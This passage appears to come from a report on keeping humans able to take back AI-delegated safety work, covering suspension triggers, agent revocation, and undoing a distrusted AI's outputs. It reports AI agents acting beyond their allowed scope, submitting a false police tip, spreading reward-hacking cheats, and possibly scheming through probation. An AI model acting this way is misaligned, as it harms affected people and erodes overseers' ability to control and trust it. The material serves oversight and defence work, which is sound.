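The developer could also keep the previous version of its AI ready to take over. An old model can sort 5,000 cases as easily as 500, so it is the only fallback here that keeps up as the number of cases grows. The developer would have to pay to keep it running with current tools, and test it from time to time on current anomalies, which may not resemble those it was approved for.

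Whether the old model helps depends on why the developer stopped trusting the new one. If an update made version 4 careless, version 3 is probably a good substitute. If version 4 turns out to be scheming and was trained much like version 3, the developer has reason to suspect both. A model from another company would be less likely to share the problem, but the developer would have to let it read confidential logs. People still need the skill to judge either replacement, so an older model gives them time but doesn't replace them.

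The simplest way to preserve the option of continuing at full speed after people take the work back is to limit volume. The grant could cap the number of cases the AI sorts at 600 a month, or whatever number the last drill showed people could handle. The developer would have to train more people before raising the cap.

For anomaly tests, a limit like this could make the developer less safe. Tests that produce 5,000 anomalies may find dangers that tests producing 600 would miss, and it would be strange to give up that information just so people could do the work by hand. A better rule would let testing grow past 600 anomalies only once the developer has a plan for stopping safely. The plan would name the releases and training runs that must wait if the AI loses its authority, and the person who can delay them. A strict limit makes more sense where stopping is dangerous, as with the monitoring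 of agents that the company can't easily halt.

The stopping plan costs little to write but may be very expensive to use, since holding a release for months would cost the company far more than 1,080 hours of drills. Executives may therefore refuse to carry it out, leaving the developer with too few people and no real willingness to stop. The developer should count stopping as a fallback only if the person named in the plan can order it without asking those who would lose money.

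### Noticing that the capacity has gone

A team's normal output doesn't show whether people are losing the ability to work without AI. Fan points out that the data companies collect on AI use can show assisted work improving while people's independent ability declines unseen. For example, the triage team might close more cases than ever in the year that its last skilled member leaves.

The developer has to measure how well people work without the AI, preferably before they have had time to prepare. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study that used "first look" data, which airlines collect when pilots fly a manoeuvre in the simulator without a briefing. A safety team could do the same by announcing a drill on the morning it starts, so that the results don't reflect a week of revision.

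The time people take per case is probably the most useful early sign. Results on the planted cases matter more but are noisier. If the team catches 18 of 20 in one drill and 14 in the next, the difference could easily be chance, and the developer would need several drills to be sure. The developer can also count the people who have sorted at least five cases by hand in the past six months. A drop from ten to four would be a clear problem, even without a statistical test. Other signs are a tool that no one can repair and a closed case whose reasoning no one can reconstruct.

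These measurements should have consequences. The grant could require the developer to choose a fallback at each renewal and show, using the latest drill, that it can carry it out. A developer that plans to continue at full speed but can finish only 400 of 500 cases would have to train people, reduce the number of cases or adopt a slower plan. Without such a requirement, a bad drill is likely to be recorded but not acted on, because the AI is still working and everyone is busy.

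### Whether people only need to judge

A developer could reasonably ask why its researchers should keep doing work that an AI does better. Heads of research regularly judge experiments that they could no longer run themselves. Checking all 5,000 cases at 20 minutes each would also take only about 1,670 hours, which requires 14 researchers instead of 83. If people only need to judge the work, much of the practice described above is a waste of expensive time.

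This argument is right about how many people need to do the work. A developer that plans to stop if it loses trust in its AI needs some people who can tell when the AI is sorting anomalies badly, not 83 who can sort them. Those people may be able to judge the sorting from a sample.

But people seem to learn judgment largely by doing. Bainbridge argued that the knowledge an operator needs develops only through use and feedback, and that people taught it only in a classroom won't understand or remember much of it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who had AI help fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill they would need to catch an AI's mistakes. The pilots in the 747 simulator almost always noticed something was wrong, but many didn't investigate or find the cause. A reviewer who can only sense that a case file is odd won't be much use if the AI has a plausible answer to every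 question.

The 20-minute figure also applies only if the reviewer can rely on the file. When the developer distrusts the AI, which is when it most needs people to be able to take over, it can no longer assume that the AI chose the right logs. Reviewers must then go back to the raw data, and their work takes closer to two hours.

Bainbridge's deeper objection is that if a plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the person who must decide whether to accept the computer's decisions has "an impossible task". This objection would apply to work that people couldn't judge even with unlimited time. It doesn't yet apply to sorting anomalies, because people can check the result by rerunning a test.

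AI can also help people become better judges. The programmers who asked it conceptual questions did far better than those who delegated the work to it, and the people in Fan's review who used an assistant to explain things kept most of what they had gained. A developer could have the AI explain old cases to new staff and then test the staff without it, provided someone checks that the explanations are right.

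In the triage example, the sensible compromise is for everyone who judges cases to also do a few by hand. Doing two routine cases each a month, along with the unusual ones they already handle, takes ten researchers 40 hours in total. The same rule would take far more time for choosing research directions, where doing the work means running a project for months. The developer would have to keep some researchers working without AI for much of the year, and would probably be tempted to cut them first because they will look like its least productive staff while the AI is trusted.

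## Withdrawing authority

In the triage example, anyone on the team may suspend the AI's grant, but the grant doesn't specify when they should. If the team doesn't decide that until something goes wrong, it will be arguing about whether to trust the AI when a release depends on the answer. The developer can settle much of this beforehand by writing down which events lead to a suspension, who may order one, what stops first and what would justify restoring the authority.

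### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is an event that the developer has agreed in advance to treat as grounds for suspension.

| Trigger | Example from the triage team | When it fires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Auditors find two wrong closures in a month | Often months after the AI gets worse | Depends on many audits and attentive auditors |
| Single grave event | The AI closes a case in which the tested model changed its monitoring software | When someone finds the case | Someone may find it late or never |
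| Changed model | The developer updates the AI or its tools | Before the new version closes a case | Fires even if the change was harmless |
| Loss of the means to check | Logs stop recording, or auditors fall behind | The same week, if someone is counting | Easy to excuse, because the AI has done nothing wrong |

A trigger that fires when auditors find two or more errors in a month is slow if they audit only 18 closures a month. If the AI wrongly closes 1% of its cases, the trigger will fire about once in six years, so false alarms are rare. If the rate rises to 5%, the trigger will fire in only 23% of months. It will then take more than four months on average to fire, by which time the AI will have wrongly closed about 80 cases.

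A single grave event is enough to suspend the anomaly grant. Closing any case on the grant's list of exclusions can count as such an event, since the team can check the logs to see whether the AI did it. The team can suspend the grant before working out whether the cause was a software fault, a careless AI or a scheming one.

The other two triggers don't depend on catching the AI in an error. The anomaly grant already lapses if the AI's version, instructions or tools change.

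Of the triggers for withdrawing authority, a busy team is most likely to overlook the loss of its ability to check the AI's decisions, because a month without audits produces no reports of errors. The terms of the grant could require prior approval again whenever the auditors complete fewer than 15 of their 18 monthly audits.

### How much suspicion is enough

These triggers rarely prove that an AI is untrustworthy, so the developer has to decide how much suspicion justifies a suspension. Let p be the probability that the AI is untrustworthy. If it is, suspending it avoids a loss L. If it isn't, the developer pays C for a needless suspension. Suspending is better on average if

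pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the developer should suspend when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 50 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The developer should therefore sometimes suspend an AI that is very probably fine.

This means accepting many false alarms. If the developer suspends the AI 50 times, each time with a 2% chance that the suspension is justified, it can expect 49 of the suspensions to be needless. The needless ones cause a total loss of 49, while the justified one avoids a loss of 50. The policy is still slightly worthwhile, but it won't feel that way to a team that has just had its twentieth false alarm. Managers should judge the person who ordered a suspension by the evidence available at the time, because someone blamed for a false alarm will hesitate to order the next suspension.

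Adding triggers also adds false alarms. With four independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of firing needlessly in a given month, the team would face about two false alarms a year. At 1% each, it would face about one every two years.

A needless suspension can make the developer less safe as well as slower. If the AI finds dangerous anomalies more reliably than ten tired researchers working through 500 cases, C has to include the dangers the researchers miss.

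### How reliance raises the threshold

If dependence on the AI raises C from 1 to 50 while L stays at 50, the threshold rises from 2% to 50%. In the first month of the triage example, suspending the AI means a busy month for ten researchers. Two years later, when the tests produce 5,000 anomalies a month, suspending it could delay a release by months. The rules of the grant have not changed, and anyone on the team can still suspend the AI, but by this calculation they should now do so only if it is more likely than not to be untrustworthy.

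Suppose the team starts with a 1% probability that the AI is untrustworthy, then sees a warning sign that is ten times as likely to come from an untrustworthy AI as from a trustworthy one. The probability rises to about 9%, which is well above the first threshold and far below the second, so the same warning would justify a suspension in the first month but not two years later.

| Cost of a needless suspension (C) | Suspend when p exceeds | How much likelier the warning must be from an untrustworthy AI, starting from 1% |
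|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 times |
| 5 | 9% | 10 times |
| 10 | 17% | 20 times |
| 25 | 33% | 50 times |
| 50 | 50% | 99 times |

L often grows too, since an AI that does more work can also do more harm. If the developer gives the AI ten times as many decisions and both C and L rise tenfold, the threshold stays at 2%. The threshold rises when C grows faster than L, for instance when skilled staff leave and the AI's duties stay the same.

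The 50% figure may even be too low. L is the harm the developer prevents by suspending an untrustworthy AI, minus the loss from the suspension itself. If the AI would do 51 units of harm, and suspending it loses the developer 50 units whether or not it is trustworthy, L is only 1 and the threshold is 98%.

A strict trigger in the grant won't solve this problem by itself. If C is 50, executives who override a suspension at a probability of 9% make the better choice by this formula. The developer therefore has to keep C low before the warning comes. At each renewal, it could estimate C from its latest drill without the AI, recalculate the threshold, and train more people or reduce the AI's work if the threshold has passed 10%. Someone who doesn't depend on the next release should make the estimate.

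### Who may suspend, and what stops first

Suspending authority on a 2% suspicion is practical only if one person can order it without waiting for a meeting. Software can make very small interventions before any person acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending one test by mistake does almost no harm, so a low threshold is reasonable.

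When a full suspension would cause a large loss, a single staff member could still order a short one. Suppose that stopping the AI indefinitely causes a loss of 50, that stopping it for three days causes a loss of only 5 because the release isn't yet late, and that three days of investigation would expose an untrustworthy AI 60% of the time. The short suspension avoids an expected loss of 30 if the AI is untrustworthy, so the team should order it when the probability p that the AI is untrustworthy exceeds 5/35, or 14%. After three days, the people responsible for the grant of authority would have to extend the suspension or lift it in writing.

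The team should first stop whatever will soonest become impossible to undo. In the triage example, it would halt new closures and the deletion of old logs, and hold any release or training run that relies on recent verdicts. If the team suspects carelessness, the AI can keep making recommendations as long as a person approves each one. Shajari describes similar steps for an AI that trades securities, which might have to accept lower limits, ask for approval or only make recommendations. If the team suspects scheming, it should also stop taking the AI's advice and stop letting it maintain the investigators' tools.

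### Why a stopped AI may still be acting

An AI that works for days at a time can leave unfinished work on other systems. It may have passed a task to a second AI, queued a job or scheduled one for later. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show why the usual signs of a successful shutdown don't prove that this work has ended.

In their example, two separate grants, A and B, authorise the same remote worker. An agent acting under grant A has placed a job in a queue and reserved what the job needs. An operator then shuts the agent down and sees that the system has acknowledged the cancellation, the agent's credential no longer works, and its process has exited. But the remote worker can still carry out the job because the queue had already accepted it.

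An acknowledged cancellation shows only that a service accepted the request or tried to act on it. Revoking a credential disables it, but the agent may already have used it to create another credential or to start a job that won't check it again. A stopped process shows only that one program has ended on one machine. Deleting the remote worker would stop the job, but it would also stop legitimate work under grant B.

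Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that deals with both problems:

1. The operator retires grant A in a central record, so that no one can issue new authority under it.
2. Every service that could carry out a protected action puts up a barrier against requests that rely on the retired grant.
3. The operator accounts for every remaining task, credential and message. Each must have ended, have taken effect before the barrier went up, or have moved explicitly to another grant that is sufficient by itself.

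Checking that inboxes and outboxes are empty can miss messages in transit. One service may report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both reports would be accurate even though the job was still active. The procedure therefore matches each message sent with a record of what happened to it.

The check has three possible outcomes. "Quiescent" means nothing in the registered systems can still take effect under the retired grant. "Not quiescent" means the operator knows of something that still can. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. If a service doesn't respond in time, the operator can't count the timeout as success.

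Zhu and Wang's 17 tests all ended as the design predicted. An action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the grant. The system rejected the action in two runs that also used barriers. It also rejected the action after a restart and when an outdated process tried to carry it out. A separately written checker accepted the records of all 17 tests and rejected 44 records that contained deliberate faults.

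The tests used no real outside services, so they are evidence that the design works as intended, but not that a developer could get the necessary information in practice. The guarantee covers only systems the operator has registered. A service that offers no reliable way to confirm what it is doing, or to block it, can't support a "quiescent" result. The procedure also doesn't reverse anything that took effect before the barriers were in place.

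The triage team could apply this by keeping a list of every system the AI can reach, including the case database, the job scheduler and any other AI it may consult. Until the check returns "quiescent", the team should keep the release on hold and assume that cases may still close.

Shajari suggests numbering each version of the AI's authority as a simpler safeguard for queued work. If someone approves a trade under version 41 and the AI's limits shrink before the trade goes through, the current version becomes 42 and the system rejects the old approval. A case database could likewise reject closures authorized under an earlier version.

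### Anthropic's cut to internet access

The clearest recent withdrawals concern what AI systems may do in the outside world, not whether people accept their judgment on safety. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour significantly less severe than the unauthorised access to outside systems it had reported earlier.

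Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the disclosure. The withdrawal was partial because it removed one kind of access from one kind of work. The condition for restoring access suggests that the company was responding more to losing its ability to check its agents than to the harm from any single action.

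One of the incidents shows how late a trigger can fire. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police had marked the tip as spam and never sent it to homicide investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

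The model had been generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. A trigger that fired only when the model broke a listed rule might therefore have missed the tip, even if someone had been watching.

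The company's earlier incidents took longer to find. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest of which dated from April, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Stopping first was sensible, since a few days without evaluations would do much less harm than another incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did), missed a set from runs that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident in that set, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The wider search found no other incident as severe, though one version of Claude may well overlook what another did wrong.

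With the triage team's 90-day log retention, a detection lag of 72 days would leave 18 days to investigate.

The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped providing internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

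### Waymo's freeway pause

California provided a clearer example of an outside body withdrawing authority from a company. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted driverless freeway operation by the robotaxi company Waymo. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department judged the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety.

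The department changed Waymo's permit without revoking it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Although the order covered only California, Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists five areas where the company had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix and Miami. Rides on city streets continued. Freeway testing with trained specialists also continued (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

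The withdrawal applied only to a certain type of road and level of supervision. Waymo could keep most of its service running, so a needless pause would cost it far less than a complete shutdown. This is a good reason to divide an AI's authority into parts from the start. If the triage AI's grant covers coding tests and tool-use tests separately, the team can suspend one without taking over all 400 cases.

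Waymo had already restricted freeway driving and made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back. Potter counts this as the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026. The earlier corrections evidently didn't justify restoring the old level of authority. This time the restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

The department doesn't lose fares while the cars stay off the freeway. Anthropic, by contrast, appears to be deciding for itself when it is confident enough to restore internet access. Someone outside the company might know less about the system but would have less reason to end the suspension early.

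### Getting authority back

A developer should write the conditions for restoring authority before it needs them. For the triage AI, the team could require a known cause for the failure, a successful rerun of the case that exposed it, and a new set of planted cases of the same kind. The AI would then spend a month making recommendations while people approve every closure. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly required reassigned teams to meet security exit criteria before returning to their earlier roles.

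The amount of evidence needed to restore a grant should depend on how much suspicion there was. After the warning in the worked example, the AI has a 9% chance of being untrustworthy. To bring that below 2%, it must pass a test that a trustworthy AI always passes and an untrustworthy one passes less than about a fifth of the time. If the team restores the grant at just under 2%, the next small warning will suspend it again. The team could instead wait until the probability falls below 0.5%, which takes a test that an untrustworthy AI passes less than one time in twenty.

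Such tests could plausibly detect carelessness, but a scheming AI on probation may pass every time. If the team suspects scheming, it might have to give the work to a different model or keep it with people.

The time and money the developer has already spent on the AI shouldn't affect the decision. If it spent a year building its triage process around the AI, it can't recover that year whether or not it suspends the grant. C should include only future costs, such as extra staff time and a delayed release. People often find this hard to accept, especially if they approved the original expense.

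Two people must sign any widening of the anomaly grant, but the head of safety testing can restore the grant alone after a suspension. She also signed the widening, so restoring the grant would help vindicate her earlier decision. The outside reviewer should have to sign the restoration too.

The people who want the AI to have authority should bear the burden of proof. The person ordering a suspension needs only enough suspicion to pass the threshold. To end the suspension, the AI's supporters have to show that the suspicion is now much less likely to be correct, with the probability below an agreed level. The standard is a probability because nobody can prove that an AI isn't scheming, and a suspension on those grounds might never end if proof were required. People should keep any decision for which the AI can't meet the standard.

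If critics had to prove that the AI was at fault, it would keep its authority when evidence was missing. For example, auditors might reopen a suspicious closure and find that the logs had expired, leaving them unable to check the AI's work or show that it was wrong.

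## Undoing the work of an AI that is no longer trusted

When the triage team suspends its AI, the cases the AI has already closed stay closed, and reports still cite them as harmless. Researchers still read logs in a viewer the AI wrote and track progress with a measure it proposed. Its verdicts are in the training data for the next model, which may already be running. Undoing this means finding the work that relied on the AI, rechecking it, and replacing it where necessary.

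The team can do this in four steps:

1. Decide from what date it no longer trusts the AI's work.
2. Trace everything that depends on work the AI has done since then.
3. Rank these items by how much harm an error would do.
4. Recheck, redo, quarantine or accept each item.

A researcher rechecks a closed case by returning to the raw logs and reaching her own verdict. She redoes it by running the test again and ignoring the old result. The team can also quarantine a case, which means nobody may rely on its verdict until someone has checked it. If an error would do little harm, the team can accept the case and keep using the verdict unchecked.

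### Retracted trials that stayed in use

Medicine has good data on what happens when people withdraw a result but not the work built on it. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,330 retracted clinical trials through the later literature. At least one of these trials had been included in each of 847 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials.

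The researchers then recalculated 3,902 of the combined results without the retracted trials. This changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of them and the statistical significance in 16.0%. About four in five kept both. Most conclusions built on bad work may therefore survive, but finding out which ones requires recalculating them.

Results that rested on few trials were the most fragile. The odds that a result changed direction were 2.6 times as high with ten trials as with 20 or more. In one review, all eight trials on whether the anti-nausea drug droperidol causes dizziness had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence. A safety team should first look for conclusions that rest on the AI's verdicts alone.

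According to a figure cited in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. Xu and colleagues found that 38% of the reviews appeared after a journal had retracted one of their trials. A total of 157 guideline documents for doctors drew on reviews whose results changed substantially, although some didn't use the affected result.

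A notice that the AI has lost its authority would probably work no better than a retraction notice. The team should instead contact the owner of each report, test and dataset that uses the AI's work, and keep each item in quarantine until its owner responds.

### Choosing the date

Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state drug laboratory, handled about 40,000 cases in just over eight years and admitted tampering in at least two dozen. The Innocence Project's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court to Vacate 21,587 Drug Conviction Cases* (2017) reports that the state's highest court threw out 21,587 cases, roughly 900 times as many. The ACLU of Massachusetts, which brought the case, later put the number at 21,332. Many of her tests may have been accurate, but the courts couldn't rely on any particular one.

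Public defenders asked the court to dismiss all the affected cases, while prosecutors recommended no new action. The court rejected both proposals and set up a three-phase procedure, according to WHDH's *court orders compromise in drug cases tainted by lab scandal*. Seven district attorneys then listed the cases they would not or could not retry, and the court dismissed those, as JURIST's *Massachusetts Supreme Court dismisses 21,000 drug convictions following chemist misconduct* (2017) explains. A safety team could adopt a similar rule and keep an important result in use only if a named person will defend it without relying on the AI's verdict.

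After a second scandal, at the state's Amherst laboratory, the court had to decide how far back to go. Sonja Farak, a chemist there, stole drugs from the laboratory and worked while high almost every day. The court ordered every conviction dismissed if it was based on a test at the laboratory between January 2009 and its closure in January 2013, including tests by other chemists, NBC Boston reports. For methamphetamine, it went back over all nine years Farak worked there, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. The dismissals covered more than 24,000 convictions in 16,449 cases.

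The triage team also needs a date from which to start its review, and the day it suspended the AI is almost certainly too late. If an update made the AI careless, the team can start from the update. If the AI caught all 40 planted cases in March but only 28 in June, the team can start from March. Suspected scheming is harder to date, because a scheming AI may have done good work for months to earn trust. The team would then have to start from that model's first decision and also consider earlier versions with similar training.

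The same training fault can affect more than one version of a model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the part of training that scores the model. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Exposing the reasoning this way is risky because a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing.

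The people responsible for the original work have a motive to choose a late date. Chappell reports in *Massachusetts Supreme Court Tosses Thousands of Drug Cases After Lab Tech Scandal* that an investigation of the Amherst case found the Attorney General's Office had withheld evidence of the extent of Farak's misconduct. In medicine, authors initiated only 9% of the retractions that Xu and colleagues studied, while journals initiated 85%. The outside reviewer who co-signed the AI's wider authority isn't neutral either, so the developer should ask someone who didn't sign to set the date.

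### Tracing what depends on the work

From that date, the team traces what each verdict led to. A closed case may have led a colleague to change a test, and the changed test may have produced results that support a safety assessment. The team should keep tracing until it reaches a pending decision, such as a release, or an irreversible one.

Tracing an error can identify work that is still sound as well as work that isn't. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded models' written reasoning in some training runs, and traced the error to several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It established that GPT-5.5 was unaffected. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that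 this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused.

Sometimes a published safety assessment relies on the distrusted AI's work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found a gap its February risk report had not considered, and then raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed at the time from "very low" to "low". A safety team should be just as ready to reopen an assessment that cites the distrusted AI's work, even if the model it covers has already been released.

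### Tools that reproduce the fault

Tools are harder to undo than reports, because a faulty tool can hide its own fault. Ken Thompson gave the classic example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, that secretly added a back door whenever it compiled the login program. It also recognised when it was compiling a new version of itself, and added the same tricks to that version. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source code therefore didn't remove the back door.

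David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a test for this. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final program should match it bit for bit. The unrelated compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. Programmers on the GNU Guix project have gone further and rebuilt their compilers in stages from a 357-byte program, which is short enough for a person to check by hand. However, the software that runs the process still comes ready-made.

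The triage team can apply Wheeler's idea to its log viewer. It could take a version from before the AI's first repair, or have someone write a simple new one, and run both on the same logs. If the AI's version leaves out lines that the other shows, the team has found a problem that it could not have found by rereading the logs in the AI's version.

People can't read a trained model's weights as they read source code, and a second training run on different data produces different weights even if nothing is wrong, so comparing the weights won't show whether the first model was compromised. The developer can go back to a copy saved before the suspect data came in and train again from there. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's risk report describes rewinding the training of Mythos after a serious alignment mistake. After retraining, a developer can compare how the old and new models behave,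 but it will notice only the differences it tests for.

### Traits that pass to a successor

Research on subliminal learning suggests that if a successor learned from the distrusted AI's verdicts, correcting the wrong ones and training it again may not be enough to repair it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained a student model on them. The student sometimes came to favour the same animal.

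Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student given the same instructions as in training mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, but in 13% without them, close to the 9% of an untrained model.

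In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights. About 97% of students that started as copies of the teacher's base model favoured the animal more strongly than any student in the control group, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When student and teacher differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a median increase of less than one point.

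*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two model families. Most of Tang and colleagues' experiments used small models and harmless preferences, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour can also pass through benign data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) warns that harmful training data can get past screening.

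The danger seems greatest when a developer trains a successor from the same starting model, which is also a convenient way to build one. If the team suspects that the old AI was scheming, it should remove everything that AI wrote from the training data, including verdicts that turned out to be right, and retrain from a copy saved before any of it was written. If the old AI was careless about one kind of anomaly, it is probably enough to correct its verdicts on that kind and test the retrained model on it.

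### Agents that have seen the bad work

Other AI agents may also have picked up habits from the distrusted AI's work without being trained on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents in teams could read their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

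Withdrawing the approval reduced copying, but most agents still copied the cheat. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw such a cheat in the record still cheated.

If the triage team only marks a bad closure "withdrawn", other agents that read the case database may keep imitating it. The team should move withdrawn work to an archive that investigators can read but agents can't, and restart any agents that have already read the work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

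These rates come mostly from one OpenAI model and only from programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A developer can run a similar experiment in advance to find out how susceptible its own agents are.

### Rechecking 3,000 cases

Suppose the AI has sorted all 500 anomalies each month under a new grant, and the team stops trusting it after six months. By then it has made 3,000 decisions. Rechecking them at two hours each takes 6,000 hours, or 20 weeks if ten researchers each spend 30 hours a week on it.

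That assumes no new work comes in. Sorting new anomalies by hand takes 230 hours a week, which leaves 70 for the old cases, so rechecking them takes about 86 weeks. The developer therefore has to pause some tests or recheck fewer cases.

Real companies could face larger backlogs. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) consider an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 records a week, Anthropic's reported rate. Clearing the alerts would take about 100 weeks at that rate, though they accept that the company could work faster in an emergency.

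The triage team can save most of the review time if it ranks the cases by what depends on them. The last column gives the largest number of wrong closures that could remain, at 95% confidence, if the researchers find no errors in the cases they read.

| Cases | Number | Recheck | Hours | Wrong closures that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next release or a successor's training depends on the closure | 300 | All | 600 | 0 |
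| Another study or test depends on the closure | 900 | 300 at random | 600 | 7 |
| Nothing else depends on the closure | 1,500 | 150 at random | 300 | 28 |
| The AI sent the case to a person, who decided it from the raw logs | 300 | None | 0 | None by the AI |

The team reads 750 cases in 1,500 hours, or five weeks instead of 20. If it finds a case in either sample that the AI wrongly closed, it should recheck every case of the same kind that the AI closed. For example, if the AI wrongly closed a case in which a model stopped halfway through a task, there may be 600 similar cases from the six months, and rereading them would take up to four more weeks.

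Sampling usually catches frequent mistakes but often misses rare ones. If five of the 1,500 closures in the third group are dangerous, a sample of 150 has a 59% chance of missing all five. A scheming AI might need only one wrong closure, which the sample would miss 90% of the time. The ranking gives more protection because the team reads every case behind the release, but only if the AI did not help record the dependencies.

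Rerunning the tests can be quicker than rechecking old verdicts. If the team runs all its tests on the version it is about to release and gets 500 anomalies, people can sort them in 1,000 person-hours, or just over three weeks. The old verdicts then matter only for models that trained on them, not for that release. Rerunning the tests works only if the AI didn't change them, and even then a rare failure may not recur.

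### Who should do the rechecking

An AI could reread the 2,700 closed cases much faster than people could, so the team may want one to do the first pass. Suppose 30 of the closures are wrong, and an older version of the distrusted AI makes the same mistake on 24 of them, while a rival company's model does so on 12. Suppose each also wrongly flags 5% of the correct closures, and people read every case it flags.

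| Who reads all 2,700 closures | Hours of human work | Wrong closures found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,400 | Up to 30 | Slow, and people get tired |
| An older version, then people | About 280 | Up to 6 | Probably shares many of the AI's mistakes |
| A rival's model, then people | About 300 | Up to 18 | Must see confidential logs, and may still share some mistakes |

The error rates are invented, and the team would have to measure real ones on cases that people have already rechecked. But a first pass by either model cuts the human work to about a week, so the choice depends on how many mistakes each model shares with the distrusted AI. An older version may share few if a recent update caused the trouble. The rival's model, like Wheeler's second compiler, can have many faults as long as they differ from those of the distrusted AI.

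When two models agree that a case is harmless, the team learns less than when they disagree, so the team should use the models to decide which cases people read first and still have people read every case a release depends on. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) recommends checking AI research with tools that are trusted for different reasons. For an anomaly, the team could rerun the test, have a person read the raw logs and have an unrelated model review the case, since a single fault is unlikely to mislead all three checks.

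Human rechecking is also imperfect, particularly for whole experiments. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that researchers with about 90 minutes and an AI assistant for each record still struggled to catch sabotage. If people catch 80% of the wrong closures they read, about six of the 30 will survive even a full recheck. The developer should have two people separately read the few cases where an error would be worst.

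### Records that must already exist

The team can't do any of this without records from before it lost trust in the AI. It needs:

- the model version, instructions, tools and date for every decision
- a note of whether the AI or a person made the decision, and whether the person looked at the raw logs
- the raw logs and the version of the test, in storage that the AI can't alter
- links from each decision to the reports, tests and training data that use it
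- the origin of every example in a training set, including which model selected it
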